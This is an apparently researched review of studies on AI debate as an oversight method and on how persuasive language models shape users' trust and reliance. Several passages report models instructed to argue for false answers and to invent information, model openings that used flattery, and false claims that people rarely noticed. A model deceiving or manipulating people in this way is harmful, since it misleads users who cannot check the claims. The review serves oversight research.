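In an Oxford-style debate, two sides argue for and against a motion and an audience decides who won. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, in 100 such debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people read each anonymised debate, chose a winner and scored the debaters from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. Raters generally scored it higher than the human debaters for clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same for convincingness, evidence and originality.

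The raters also gave their own opinion of the motion before and after reading. They tended to move towards the side they had declared the winner, whether a person or the model had argued it. The better arguments may have changed their minds, or they may have given the win to the side they were already drifting towards. On a factual question, a judge who follows the better debater will reach the wrong answer whenever that debater is defending it.

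In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) compared readers' opinions with formal rules for deciding who won. Their software classifies each sentence of a debate as one of six moves, such as making a claim, asking why or giving a reason. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. Thirteen computer science students and nine versions of GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium held 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Then 3,234 people read pairs of short excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker.

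Robinson and colleagues ranked the debaters using Elo-equivalent ratings, calculated once from the readers' choices and once from the formal results. In the readers' ratings, all nine versions of the models ranked above every student. Under the formal rules, a student whom readers had placed 15th came first, and five students made the top ten (the paper's text says six, but its ranking lists five). For each of the three models, readers preferred the version that used several cooperating agents and retrieved supporting material. With GPT-4o and Grok 3, that version did worst under the formal rules.

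Robinson and colleagues conclude that models are better at sounding persuasive than at arguing logically. However, their formal result mainly reflects which debaters conceded. Each model decided for itself whether it had lost, so a model prone to agreeing could concede a debate that a stubborn student would have continued. Many pairs of debaters never faced each other, and the study includes no significance tests. The students were also much easier to outperform than Belluzzo and colleagues' experienced debaters, which may explain why the models' lead with readers was so much larger. Neither ranking measures truth, because policy questions like these have no established correct answers.

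### Contested claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues measured how accurately people judged claims on a subject they already had strong opinions about. They chose 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as whether cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Half of the 68 American judges held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. In each debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued for three rounds that a claim was true while another argued that it was false, and the judge could question them. The debaters could cite web pages from a collection that included misinformation, so the one defending the false answer also had sources to quote.

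The judges answered before and after each session. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies:

| Judges | Consultancy, before → after | Debate, before → after | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream views | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical views | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% | 4.7 points |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. According to the paper's abstract, the improvement was greatest for people with mainstream beliefs, but only debate's lead over consultancy was larger in that group. This was because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. The difference in lead between the groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.13 in a model that allows for each person judging several claims), as could the 4.7-point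 lead among sceptics (*p* = 0.2).

The two groups were also closer in accuracy than their labels suggest. Before seeing any arguments, sceptics judged 62.0% of the claims in the debate sessions correctly, and mainstream judges 64.2%. A general opinion about the pandemic evidently did little to help people judge specific claims.

The comparison between protocols also has a weakness, because the debate judges were a selected group with some practice. All 68 judges did consultancies first. Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Their starting accuracy was only 1.8 points higher, so they did not know much more about the subject, but the selection may have favoured people who read arguments carefully.

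These figures come from the first version of the study, in which people judged only COVID-19 claims and only models judged climate change claims. The later version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges for the climate claims and reports that debate led by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. Since the COVID-19 lead was 10 points, the climate lead was probably closer to 4.

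### Deferring to the machine and keeping to one's beliefs

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer over one's own judgement. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. When a consultant disagrees with the judge, automation bias pulls the judge towards the consultant's answer and confirmation bias pulls the judge back. Rahman and colleagues report what happened in each combination:

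| Consultant argued for | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Judge's final answer was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | Correct | 135 | 89.6% |
| The correct answer | Wrong | 83 | 74.7% |
| The wrong answer | Correct | 140 | 49.3% |
| The wrong answer | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

Judges changed their answer in about 60% of sessions in which the consultant disagreed with them and about 14% of those in which it agreed. Consultants defending a falsehood talked judges out of the correct answer half the time. Mainstream judges gave up a correct answer in 60.5% of these sessions and sceptics in 39.1%, which accounts for much of the harm consultancy did to the mainstream group.

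Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often made judges resist the consultant, but their figures are more consistent with judges deferring to it. The study can't establish that this was automation bias, because it had no human consultants for comparison. The judges may have trusted the consultant because it was a computer, or because it offered citations that nobody disputed.

In a debate, the judge hears competing answers instead of a single answer from a model. Mainstream judges switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Sceptical judges' changes of mind did not differ clearly between debate and consultancy. Judges may still defer to whichever debater sounds more authoritative, and raters in Belluzzo and colleagues' study found that the model sounded more confident than people did.

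Debate had less effect on judges who were sure of a wrong answer. Judges who began wrong with less than 40% confidence corrected themselves in 61.5% of debates, but those with over 70% confidence did so in 33.3%. Confirmation bias could produce this pattern, but so could caution, because someone with a firm opinion should need more evidence to abandon it. To isolate the bias, an experimenter would have to show that judges rate the same argument differently depending on whether they like its conclusion.

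A debater who knew the judge's opinions might learn to exploit them. Rahman and colleagues tested a mild form of this on model judges with simulated beliefs. The judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters could read a description of the judge and 77.3% when they could not. These debaters had not trained against the judges, so they had no chance to learn which appeals to a judge's beliefs worked.

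### Unfamiliar discoveries

Carro and colleagues chose topics that people would have weaker opinions about. Their 507 participants judged statements about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs and images of black holes. Each person read only one debate or took part in one consultancy, so nobody could learn from an earlier one.

Carro and colleagues first asked participants to choose between a true and a false general statement, for example about whether people have ever built reliable supersonic aircraft. They kept roughly equal numbers of people who chose correctly and incorrectly. Each person then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After the debate or consultancy, they chose again.

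Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the specific statements in three turns of up to 100 words, and each had to stay consistent with one of the general statements. In one debate, the debater defending the true statement cited Concorde and said that the United States had restricted an existing market when it banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The opponent, which had to maintain that no such aircraft worked reliably, argued that a government cannot ban something that does not exist. The consistency rule stopped the debaters from drifting into agreement, but it also required one of them to defend a broad falsehood that some participants could have recognised from memory.

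Three groups of participants read a debate and then answered the same question again. Two of these groups later discussed it, so their answers before the discussion also test the effect of debate alone.

| Condition | People | Correct before | Correct after | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, before a discussion among people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
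| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |

The *p*-values account for the number of tests, because the more comparisons a study makes, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. The correction raises each *p*-value, up to a maximum of 1. A value of 1.0 means that the study found no good evidence of a change, but it doesn't show that nothing changed.

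### How much debate helped

In the main debate group, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the correct one and 4 switched the other way, which is good evidence that the debates helped people find the correct answer. But this group started with an unusually low score, which left more room for improvement. Its final score of 53 correct answers out of 92 is also not clearly better than guessing, which would produce a score at least that high about 9% of the time.

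Combining the three groups that answered the same question before and after the debate gives a steadier estimate. Of those 324 people, 157 (48.5%) were right before the debate and 190 (58.6%) were right after it. The debate led 58 people to switch from a wrong answer to the right one, and 25 to switch from the right answer to a wrong one. The larger sample gives stronger evidence that debate helped, but the gain is about 10 percentage points instead of 16.

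The evidence for a difference between debate and consultancy is weaker. Carro and colleagues report that debate produced a significant gain and consultancy did not, but this does not show that the two differ. The final scores were nine points apart, a gap that would often arise by chance in groups of this size (*p* is about 0.25). The gains were 19 points apart, which would arise by chance less often (*p* is about 0.03, unadjusted for other tests), but much of that gap comes from the debate group's low starting score.

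Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit transferred to related questions. People who read a debate about one statement and then judged another on the same topic were right 58.4% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval (49% to 67%) includes chance accuracy. The paper also argues for transfer on the grounds that this score was almost the same as the 57.6% for people who answered the debated question. The uncertainty on that difference is about 14 points either way, so the data are also compatible with much weaker transfer, or none.

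People's general beliefs still mattered after the debate. In the main debate group, accuracy on the specific question rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among people who had started with the correct general belief, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those who had started with the wrong one. The second group gained more but had more room to improve, and neither change is significant on its own. More than half of the second group still chose the false statement after reading the case against it.

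### Confidence and voting

If confident judges are usually right, a developer can discard doubtful verdicts or give them less weight. Carro and colleagues tested this on the combined verdicts of people who had read a debate, and found that more confident verdicts were more often correct. Overall, 61.3% of the verdicts were correct, compared with 74.0% of those given with at least 75% confidence. Raising the threshold to 85% increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left just 27.6% of the verdicts.

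Judges can become more confident without becoming more accurate. Consultancy raised their average confidence from 57.4% to 73.4%, while their accuracy fell slightly. Debate raised their confidence less, from 58.2% to 67.9%, and their accuracy also rose.

Rahman and colleagues found a similar contrast using the Brier score, on which lower is better. Debate improved their judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. After a consultancy, the judges would have scored better by always stating 50% confidence, which gives a score of 0.25. They were overconfident even after a debate, whereas Khan and colleagues' human judges, who were trained, were underconfident.

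To test voting, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The team formed the groups from existing answers, without the participants' knowledge. In a weighted vote, each vote counts in proportion to the voter's confidence, so one person who is 90% confident outvotes two who are each 40% confident.

Weighted voting raised the groups' accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest figure in the human study. Simple majority voting raised it from 43.1% to 62.5%. Both gains are significant (*p* = 0.028), but they measure how much the debates helped groups, not how much voting helped. Single judges in the overlapping pool were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so majority voting added about one percentage point and weighted voting about four. Weighted voting beat simple voting by two groups, with 47 correct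 instead of 45.

Discussing the question did not make people more accurate. When small groups discussed it in a chat room for three to ten minutes, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. When people discussed it with two models arguing opposite sides, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change. Average confidence rose by about five points in both cases. A developer who wants several opinions would therefore do better to collect them separately, which is also cheaper.

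### Whether models can stand in for people

Experiments with human judges are expensive, so researchers often use weaker models as substitutes, as Kenton and colleagues did in 2024. In an experiment about human oversight, the substitute needs to make the same choices as people, including their mistakes, even if that makes its verdicts less accurate.

Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas based on their human judges, including age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. After a debate, the model with these personas judged correctly about 78% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. The paper does not establish why imitating a person, sometimes one with false beliefs, would make a model more accurate.

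In debates, personas did not bring the model's verdicts closer to people's. The model agreed with the human verdicts 67.9% of the time without personas and 66.1% with them. Two judges who are right 70% and 78% of the time would agree on about 61% of true-or-false questions even if their mistakes were unrelated, so 66.1% agreement shows only a little shared behaviour. In consultancy, however, personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

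Carro and colleagues found greater differences. They tested model judges both without any instructions about what to believe and with an instruction to hold either the true or the false general belief. They meant the second version to resemble the human experiment, in which about half of the participants began with a false belief.

| Judge | No assigned belief, before → after debate | Assigned beliefs, before → after debate |
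|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% (significant) | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% (significant) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% (significant) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |

Without assigned beliefs, these models already knew most of the answers, so debate could do little to improve their accuracy. They were weaker than the debaters on general benchmarks but much better informed than the human judges. Three small open models also became less accurate after debate, but only Gemma 3 4B's drop was significant. Its accuracy fell from 72.3% before it read any arguments to 47.5%, about the level of guessing.

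When models were assigned beliefs, debate raised accuracy for some and lowered it for others, a difference that is lost in the averages. Among models told to hold the false belief, debate reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% and GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. The accuracy of people with false beliefs had risen from 20.0% to 44.4%. The models were instructed to answer from their assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons. A model that kept its assigned belief may therefore have been following the first part of its instructions, whereas nobody has asked people to keep their mistaken beliefs.

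Debate was little better than consultancy for Claude Sonnet 4. Without assigned beliefs, its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% with consultancy, and slightly less with debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, as in the story experiments, and less when the judge has to give up an existing belief. They also suspect that Claude Sonnet 4 was too similar in ability to the debaters to benefit, and that the small models were too weak to evaluate the arguments. These explanations are tentative because they did not vary the ability gap separately.

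Discussion barely changed accuracy in groups of people, but it reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus. Accuracy fell because the models conformed to the majority. Judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority.

Carro and colleagues suggest that false positions may have been more persuasive in these discussions, which would count against the idea that lies are harder to defend than to refute. In groups of three that did not have to agree, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. But the difference was not significant after allowing for confidence (*p* = 0.22). The models may also have held to the false belief because it was the more unusual instruction.

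The pattern reversed in panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, where discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These panels had scored 61.3% before reading the debate, so the whole procedure raised their accuracy by only three percentage points.

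## What persuasive models do to users' trust

Most people who use a language model read one model's answer, with no opposing argument. Unlike the judge in a consultancy, they asked the question themselves and may have no reason to suspect that the answer is wrong. A persuasive model serves them well if they accept its correct answers and reject its incorrect ones. Whether they do this is a separate question from how much they trust the model.

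### Trust and appropriate reliance

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Someone can distrust a model and still follow its advice because checking it would take an hour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

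Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user who accepts every answer is also right 80 times. A warier user accepts 70% of the answers, whether or not they are correct. This user keeps 56 correct answers and overturns 6 wrong ones, so is right only 62 times, even though over-reliance, the share of wrong answers accepted, has fallen from 100% to 70%. Another user accepts 95% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones, and is right 86 times. Trusting a model more or less tends to move both acceptance rates in the same direction, but appropriate reliance requires accepting correct answers more often than wrong ones.

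Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that this definition judges a decision by how it turns out. A user who knows nothing about tax law and follows a model that is right 95% of the time has decided sensibly, even when the model is wrong. Fok and Weld would ask instead whether people defer to a model when they can expect it to do better than they would alone. To meet that standard, users have to know how reliable the model is.

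### Advisers that were always right or always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues tested whether people can learn this from conversation. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One asked whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. Participants did about as well as if they had guessed. Each then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In three of the four experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed it to argue for an assigned answer and allowed it to invent information.

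The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. It agreed with the participant's original answer in two of these conversations and disagreed with it in the other two. In the fifth it always disagreed, and Jones and colleagues measured how many people switched to its answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

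| Experiment and adviser | People | Saw correct answers? | Fifth question | Switched: adviser always right before | Switched: right half the time | Switched: never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, GPT-4.5 | 123 | Yes | Participant unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, GPT-4.5 | 128 | No | Participant unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, GPT-4.5 | 106 | Yes | Participant confident and correct | 67% | not tested | 21% |
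| 3, GPT-4.5 | 97 | No | Participant confident and correct | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, GPT-5 | 140 | Yes | Participant confident, right or wrong | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, another person | 123 | Yes | Participant confident, right or wrong | 51% | 45% | not tested |

People who received feedback followed a model with a good record far more than one with a bad record, but without feedback the record made no clear difference. In the third experiment, a model that had been wrong in every conversation still talked 48% of people out of a correct answer, compared with 38% for the model that had previously been right. This difference could be due to chance.

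Feedback didn't fully protect people either. In the first experiment, 61% followed an adviser they had just seen fail four times. Some would have switched anyway because they were unsure. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this as (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the person's initial confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Average confidence on these questions was 0.21, which gives about 40%. The share who followed the discredited adviser was therefore about 20 percentage points higher than uncertainty alone would explain.

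In the third experiment, after four conversations in which the adviser had proved reliable, 67% of this group gave up a correct answer in the fifth, though they had been about 95% sure of it. This was not appropriate reliance, because the adviser was wrong in that conversation, whatever its record. By Fok and Weld's standard, though, they may have behaved sensibly. Confidence was a poor guide on these questions, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. But the result also means that a good record makes a model's occasional falsehoods more convincing.

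Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and then lose trust rather than gain it. Reliance was high from the start, and GPT-5 won 83% of the first conversations in which it disagreed with someone. The third experiment fits this conclusion less well. The adviser that had always been right persuaded 67% of people who had seen the correct answers, but only 38% of those who had not. With 39 to 61 people in each group, this 29-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Seeing confirmation that a model has been right seems to increase people's trust in it, at least when the model contradicts something they are sure of.

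People without feedback noticed some falsehoods. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the adviser won 81% of its disagreements when it argued for the correct answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. Yet people who had resisted its false claims were no more wary of it in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were confident enough to keep their own answer, but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

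Participants' opinions of the advisers also did not match how often they followed them. In the first experiment, participants rated the adviser that was never right 2.5 out of 7 for reliability on average, but most still followed it. In the second, they recognised that the adviser with the perfect record made fewer errors, but followed it no more often than the others. A company that only surveys its users about trust could therefore miss serious over-reliance. Participants also could not tell why an adviser was wrong. After four false answers in a row, they thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely, although the adviser had instructions to mislead them.

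The participants in the first three experiments were students at one American university, and nobody earned money for being right. Five short conversations in one sitting are also a poor substitute for months of use, when people might discover some of a model's mistakes.

### When the truth was more persuasive

A truth advantage could protect users even without feedback, because they would reject false advice more often than true advice. In the first two experiments, no such advantage appeared in the fifth conversation. But when Jones and colleagues combined the conversations in which the adviser's record could not distort the comparison, the models won 81% of disagreements when they were right and 71% when they were wrong.

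The advantage grew with the listener's confidence, from an estimated 1 percentage point or so for people who were 50% confident in their original answer to about 17 points for people who were 90% confident. The increase came mainly from people who started with the right answer. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the estimated chance of talking them into the wrong answer fell from 82% to 60%. For people who started with the wrong answer, the estimated chance of correcting them fell only from 83% to 77%.

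True answers seem to have persuaded people more than false ones when the listeners already knew enough to resist a falsehood. But people usually consult a model about things they don't know, where this protection is weakest. Conversation also mattered. In the third experiment, when the adviser named an answer without giving reasons, people were about as likely to switch to a false answer as to a true one.

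Part of the truth advantage came from models conceding. Across the four experiments, models conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a falsehood, and in one of the 1,467 in which they defended the truth. They conceded most often when they had to argue that a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half of its tenth-day size on day five, rather than day nine. Without the conversations that ended in a concession, the overall truth advantage was slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.053), though confident people still resisted falsehoods better. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, partly because Jones and colleagues had removed the questions that caused the most concessions. If newer models stick to assigned falsehoods more reliably, users will lose a clue that exposed some earlier models.

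Being right gave human advisers a clearer advantage. In the fifth conversation, they won 65% of disagreements when they were right and 33% when they were wrong. They won 26% when arguing for false answers they had rejected at the start, compared with 43% for false answers they had originally chosen. This supports the idea that people argue badly for what they don't believe. The experiments cannot show whether the same is true of models, because the correct answer was also the one the model would normally have given.

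Across the fourth experiment, including conversations where the adviser agreed with the participant, people ended up choosing GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. Jones and colleagues describe this as greater trust in language models, but the models may have argued better. Nobody told participants whether their adviser was human, though 94% of those talking to GPT-5 guessed correctly. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers'. The human advisers often knew little about the subject, and even when defending the correct answer they included a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

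Participants who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves as experts in the subject were not. Models were more likely to succeed when their opening message contained flattery. Jones and colleagues did not vary flattery experimentally, so it may not have caused the difference.

### Why AI out-persuaded expert debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively, a harder test than amateurs arguing about physics. The experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The six models included Claude Opus 4.6 and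 GPT-5.4.

The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points towards their side, and AI moved people 4.6 points further. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2 points.

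Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap. For eight hours, 43 of the debaters practised with a tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their effect afterwards was 9.7 points. The improvement could have been due to chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies worked better. They had averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI's replies to an average of about 55 words and 92 seconds, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

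Hackenburg and colleagues found that, across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Counting only accurate claims lowered this to 75%. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

These results suggest that AI persuades largely by supplying more information, but they don't establish exactly how. The limit changed length and speed together, and the researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own. Each extra claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one fact that matters to a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing its contents. Hackenburg and colleagues add that long, fast replies may have left people less opportunity to think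 of objections.

People rarely noticed when claims were false. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt that they had learned more when they heard more false claims, as they did when they heard more true ones. Users therefore cannot count on noticing the loss of accuracy that pressure to persuade caused in the earlier political experiments.

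Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its lead over human persuaders was still detectable, at 1.5 points. The researchers did not test whether regular conversations would sustain the effect.

Telling people they are talking to an AI may not help much. De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, collected 38 debates between people and GPT-4-era models and found that people were more critical of a model's arguments when they knew or suspected an AI was involved. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Even if a label worked, it might only make users more sceptical of everything the model says, including what is true.

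### Showing the other side

If users over-rely on a single explanation, a developer could also show them the opposing case. Two experiments from 2023 tried this. The AI systems they used are now obsolete, so the results are of historical interest as evidence about AI, but they are still informative about how people respond to conflicting explanations.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check against Wikipedia. Depending on the group, participants saw the claim alone, passages from Wikipedia, an explanation by GPT-3.5 of its verdict, the passages with that explanation, or two explanations by GPT-3.5, one supporting the claim and one refuting it. GPT-3.5's own verdict was right for 78% of the claims. Subtracting people's accuracy on the other 22% from 100% shows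 how often they agreed with a wrong verdict:

| What people saw | Agreed with GPT-3.5 when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 10 points |
| One explanation | 87% | 65% | 22 points |
| Supporting and refuting explanations | 73% | 44% | 29 points |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 33 points |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 57% | 30 points |

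Showing people both sides greatly reduced over-reliance, but it also made them miss more of the correct verdicts. The gap between how often they agreed with correct verdicts and how often they agreed with wrong ones grew by seven points, which is slight evidence that they became better at telling good advice from bad. People who only read the passages did at least as well. Each group had only 16 people, so small differences in this gap between groups mean little.

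Overall accuracy with both explanations works out to about 69%, below the 74% that people reached with one. If the rates in the table held, a single explanation would give higher accuracy whenever the model was right more than 60% of the time. For a model that is right on 95 claims out of 100, showing both sides would cause about 13 extra mistakes on those 95 and prevent about one on the other five. Showing both is worthwhile only if following a wrong answer is much worse for the user than rejecting a right one. The rates would probably change with a better model, however, since it could write both a stronger refutation of a false claim and a stronger defence of it.

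Si and colleagues also asked people how they had decided. In 42% of cases, they chose whichever side sounded more convincing. In 27%, they relied on both explanations supporting the same answer, which happened because GPT-3.5 had failed to argue for the other one. That clue would be missing with a model that can defend any position. For the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins, the supporting explanation cited Wikipedia for third place and the refuting one cited it for fifth. Neither responded to the other, and people who had no passage to consult could only guess which one had reported Wikipedia correctly.

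### Disagreement from another model

*Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) used a simpler kind of explanation. Its 178 participants tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones using a program that gave a verdict and highlighted the words it was based on. One group also saw the verdict and highlighted words of a second program that disagreed with the first.

People who saw a second program dissent from the main program's verdict followed the main program's wrong verdicts less often than people who saw only the main program's explanation. They also reported the least trust in AI of any group. Another group saw the main program's evidence for and against its verdict, but still followed more wrong verdicts than the group that saw the dissent. Extra information from the main program therefore did not have the same effect as a second program's disagreement.

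Accuracy did not change significantly, which Reingold and colleagues take as a sign that dissent did no harm. But accuracy should have risen if people had rejected only bad advice. The main program was wrong on 8 of the 20 reviews, so if over-reliance fell by 15 points, people would avoid 1.2 mistakes on average. Accuracy would then stay exactly the same only if they also rejected an additional 10% of the 12 correct verdicts. The experiment is good evidence that dissent made people more cautious, but not that it made them better at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones.

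### Evidence beside the explanation

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when users can check the evidence. They gave 208 people eight fact-checking claims, each with a language model's verdict, its stated certainty and two source documents they could click to open. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third read neither. For each claim, people chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

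People used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones, and neither kind of explanation made a significant difference. This contrasts with the 2023 finding that an explanation drew people towards wrong answers. The explanations in Warren and colleagues' experiment quoted the documents, so people could compare the two. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. According to the explanation, the claim came from a shortened quotation. In the full version, which readers could find in the document, the writer said this only of badly placed windmills and added that one on a good site could generate that much energy within three years.

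*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this experiment, adds that people often used the evidence to identify persuasive but misleading explanations. However, every participant had access to the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents protected them. Choosing to do more research was also an easy way to avoid deciding, because nobody had to carry it out.

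Convenience probably made people more willing to check. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier studies people followed links to outside websites between 10% and 28% of the time. Explanations made people check less. Among people given no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups given one. Because the documents did not name their sources, some people treated statistics as a sign of credibility, which a persuasive model could easily exploit.

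Warren and colleagues report that participants who trusted the system more said they used the evidence somewhat less. They also report that these participants followed the system's verdicts more often, but the correlation they give is positive for all participants together and negative within each of the three groups. These figures cannot all be right, because the groups did not differ in trust and hardly differed in how often they followed the system.

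### A product that shows users a debate

None of these reliance studies showed users a debate between two models. In experiments with human judges, debate has often made people somewhat more accurate than a single consultant did, but those judges had to choose between two prepared answers. A product that used debate would have to work for people who ask questions without listing possible answers, and whose model is usually right.

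If users always saw an opponent, disagreement would be a weaker sign that an answer is doubtful. Reingold and colleagues' second program disagreed because it had reached a different verdict. In a debate with assigned sides, the opponent objects every time, so users can't judge from the objection alone how doubtful the answer is. An answer that is almost certainly right could seem uncertain. A developer could avoid this by showing a debate only when independent models disagree. Si and colleagues similarly suggest showing an explanation when the model is probably right and the source passages when it is probably wrong. Both approaches miss errors that the models share or make confidently.

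A debate would be most useful where the user already agrees with the model. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they like its conclusion. A single model that confirms a user's mistake may therefore get little scrutiny, while a debate always includes an argument against the mistake. That argument may still fail to persuade the user, as it did with most of the COVID-19 judges who began confident in a wrong answer.

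Products could easily adopt some features of debate experiments. They could show each quotation next to its source document, as Warren and colleagues did, and have software check the wording. They could also give both sides the same short word limit. Without one, a user might face dozens of claims from each side, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that few users would notice which were false. No one has tested whether short turns make people more accurate or only harder to persuade.

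It is also unclear whether users would learn when to rely on debates. If both debaters are copies of one model, neither can build a reputation of its own, so users would have to learn how often debates lead them to the right answer. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that they would not learn this without feedback. Hearing both sides might even leave them more confident in a wrong conclusion than a single answer would. Researchers could test this by repeating the five conversations with an added opponent. Jones and colleagues recommend trying Khan and colleagues' debate format on questions like their own.

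Such a test should separately record how often people accept correct answers and how often they accept incorrect ones, since trust could fall because people accept fewer of either. It should also record whether people read the debate, because users of a product could skip it and take the first answer they see. Participants in Si and colleagues' experiment, who were paid for their time, took two and a half minutes to check a claim with the Wikipedia passages and one minute with a single explanation.
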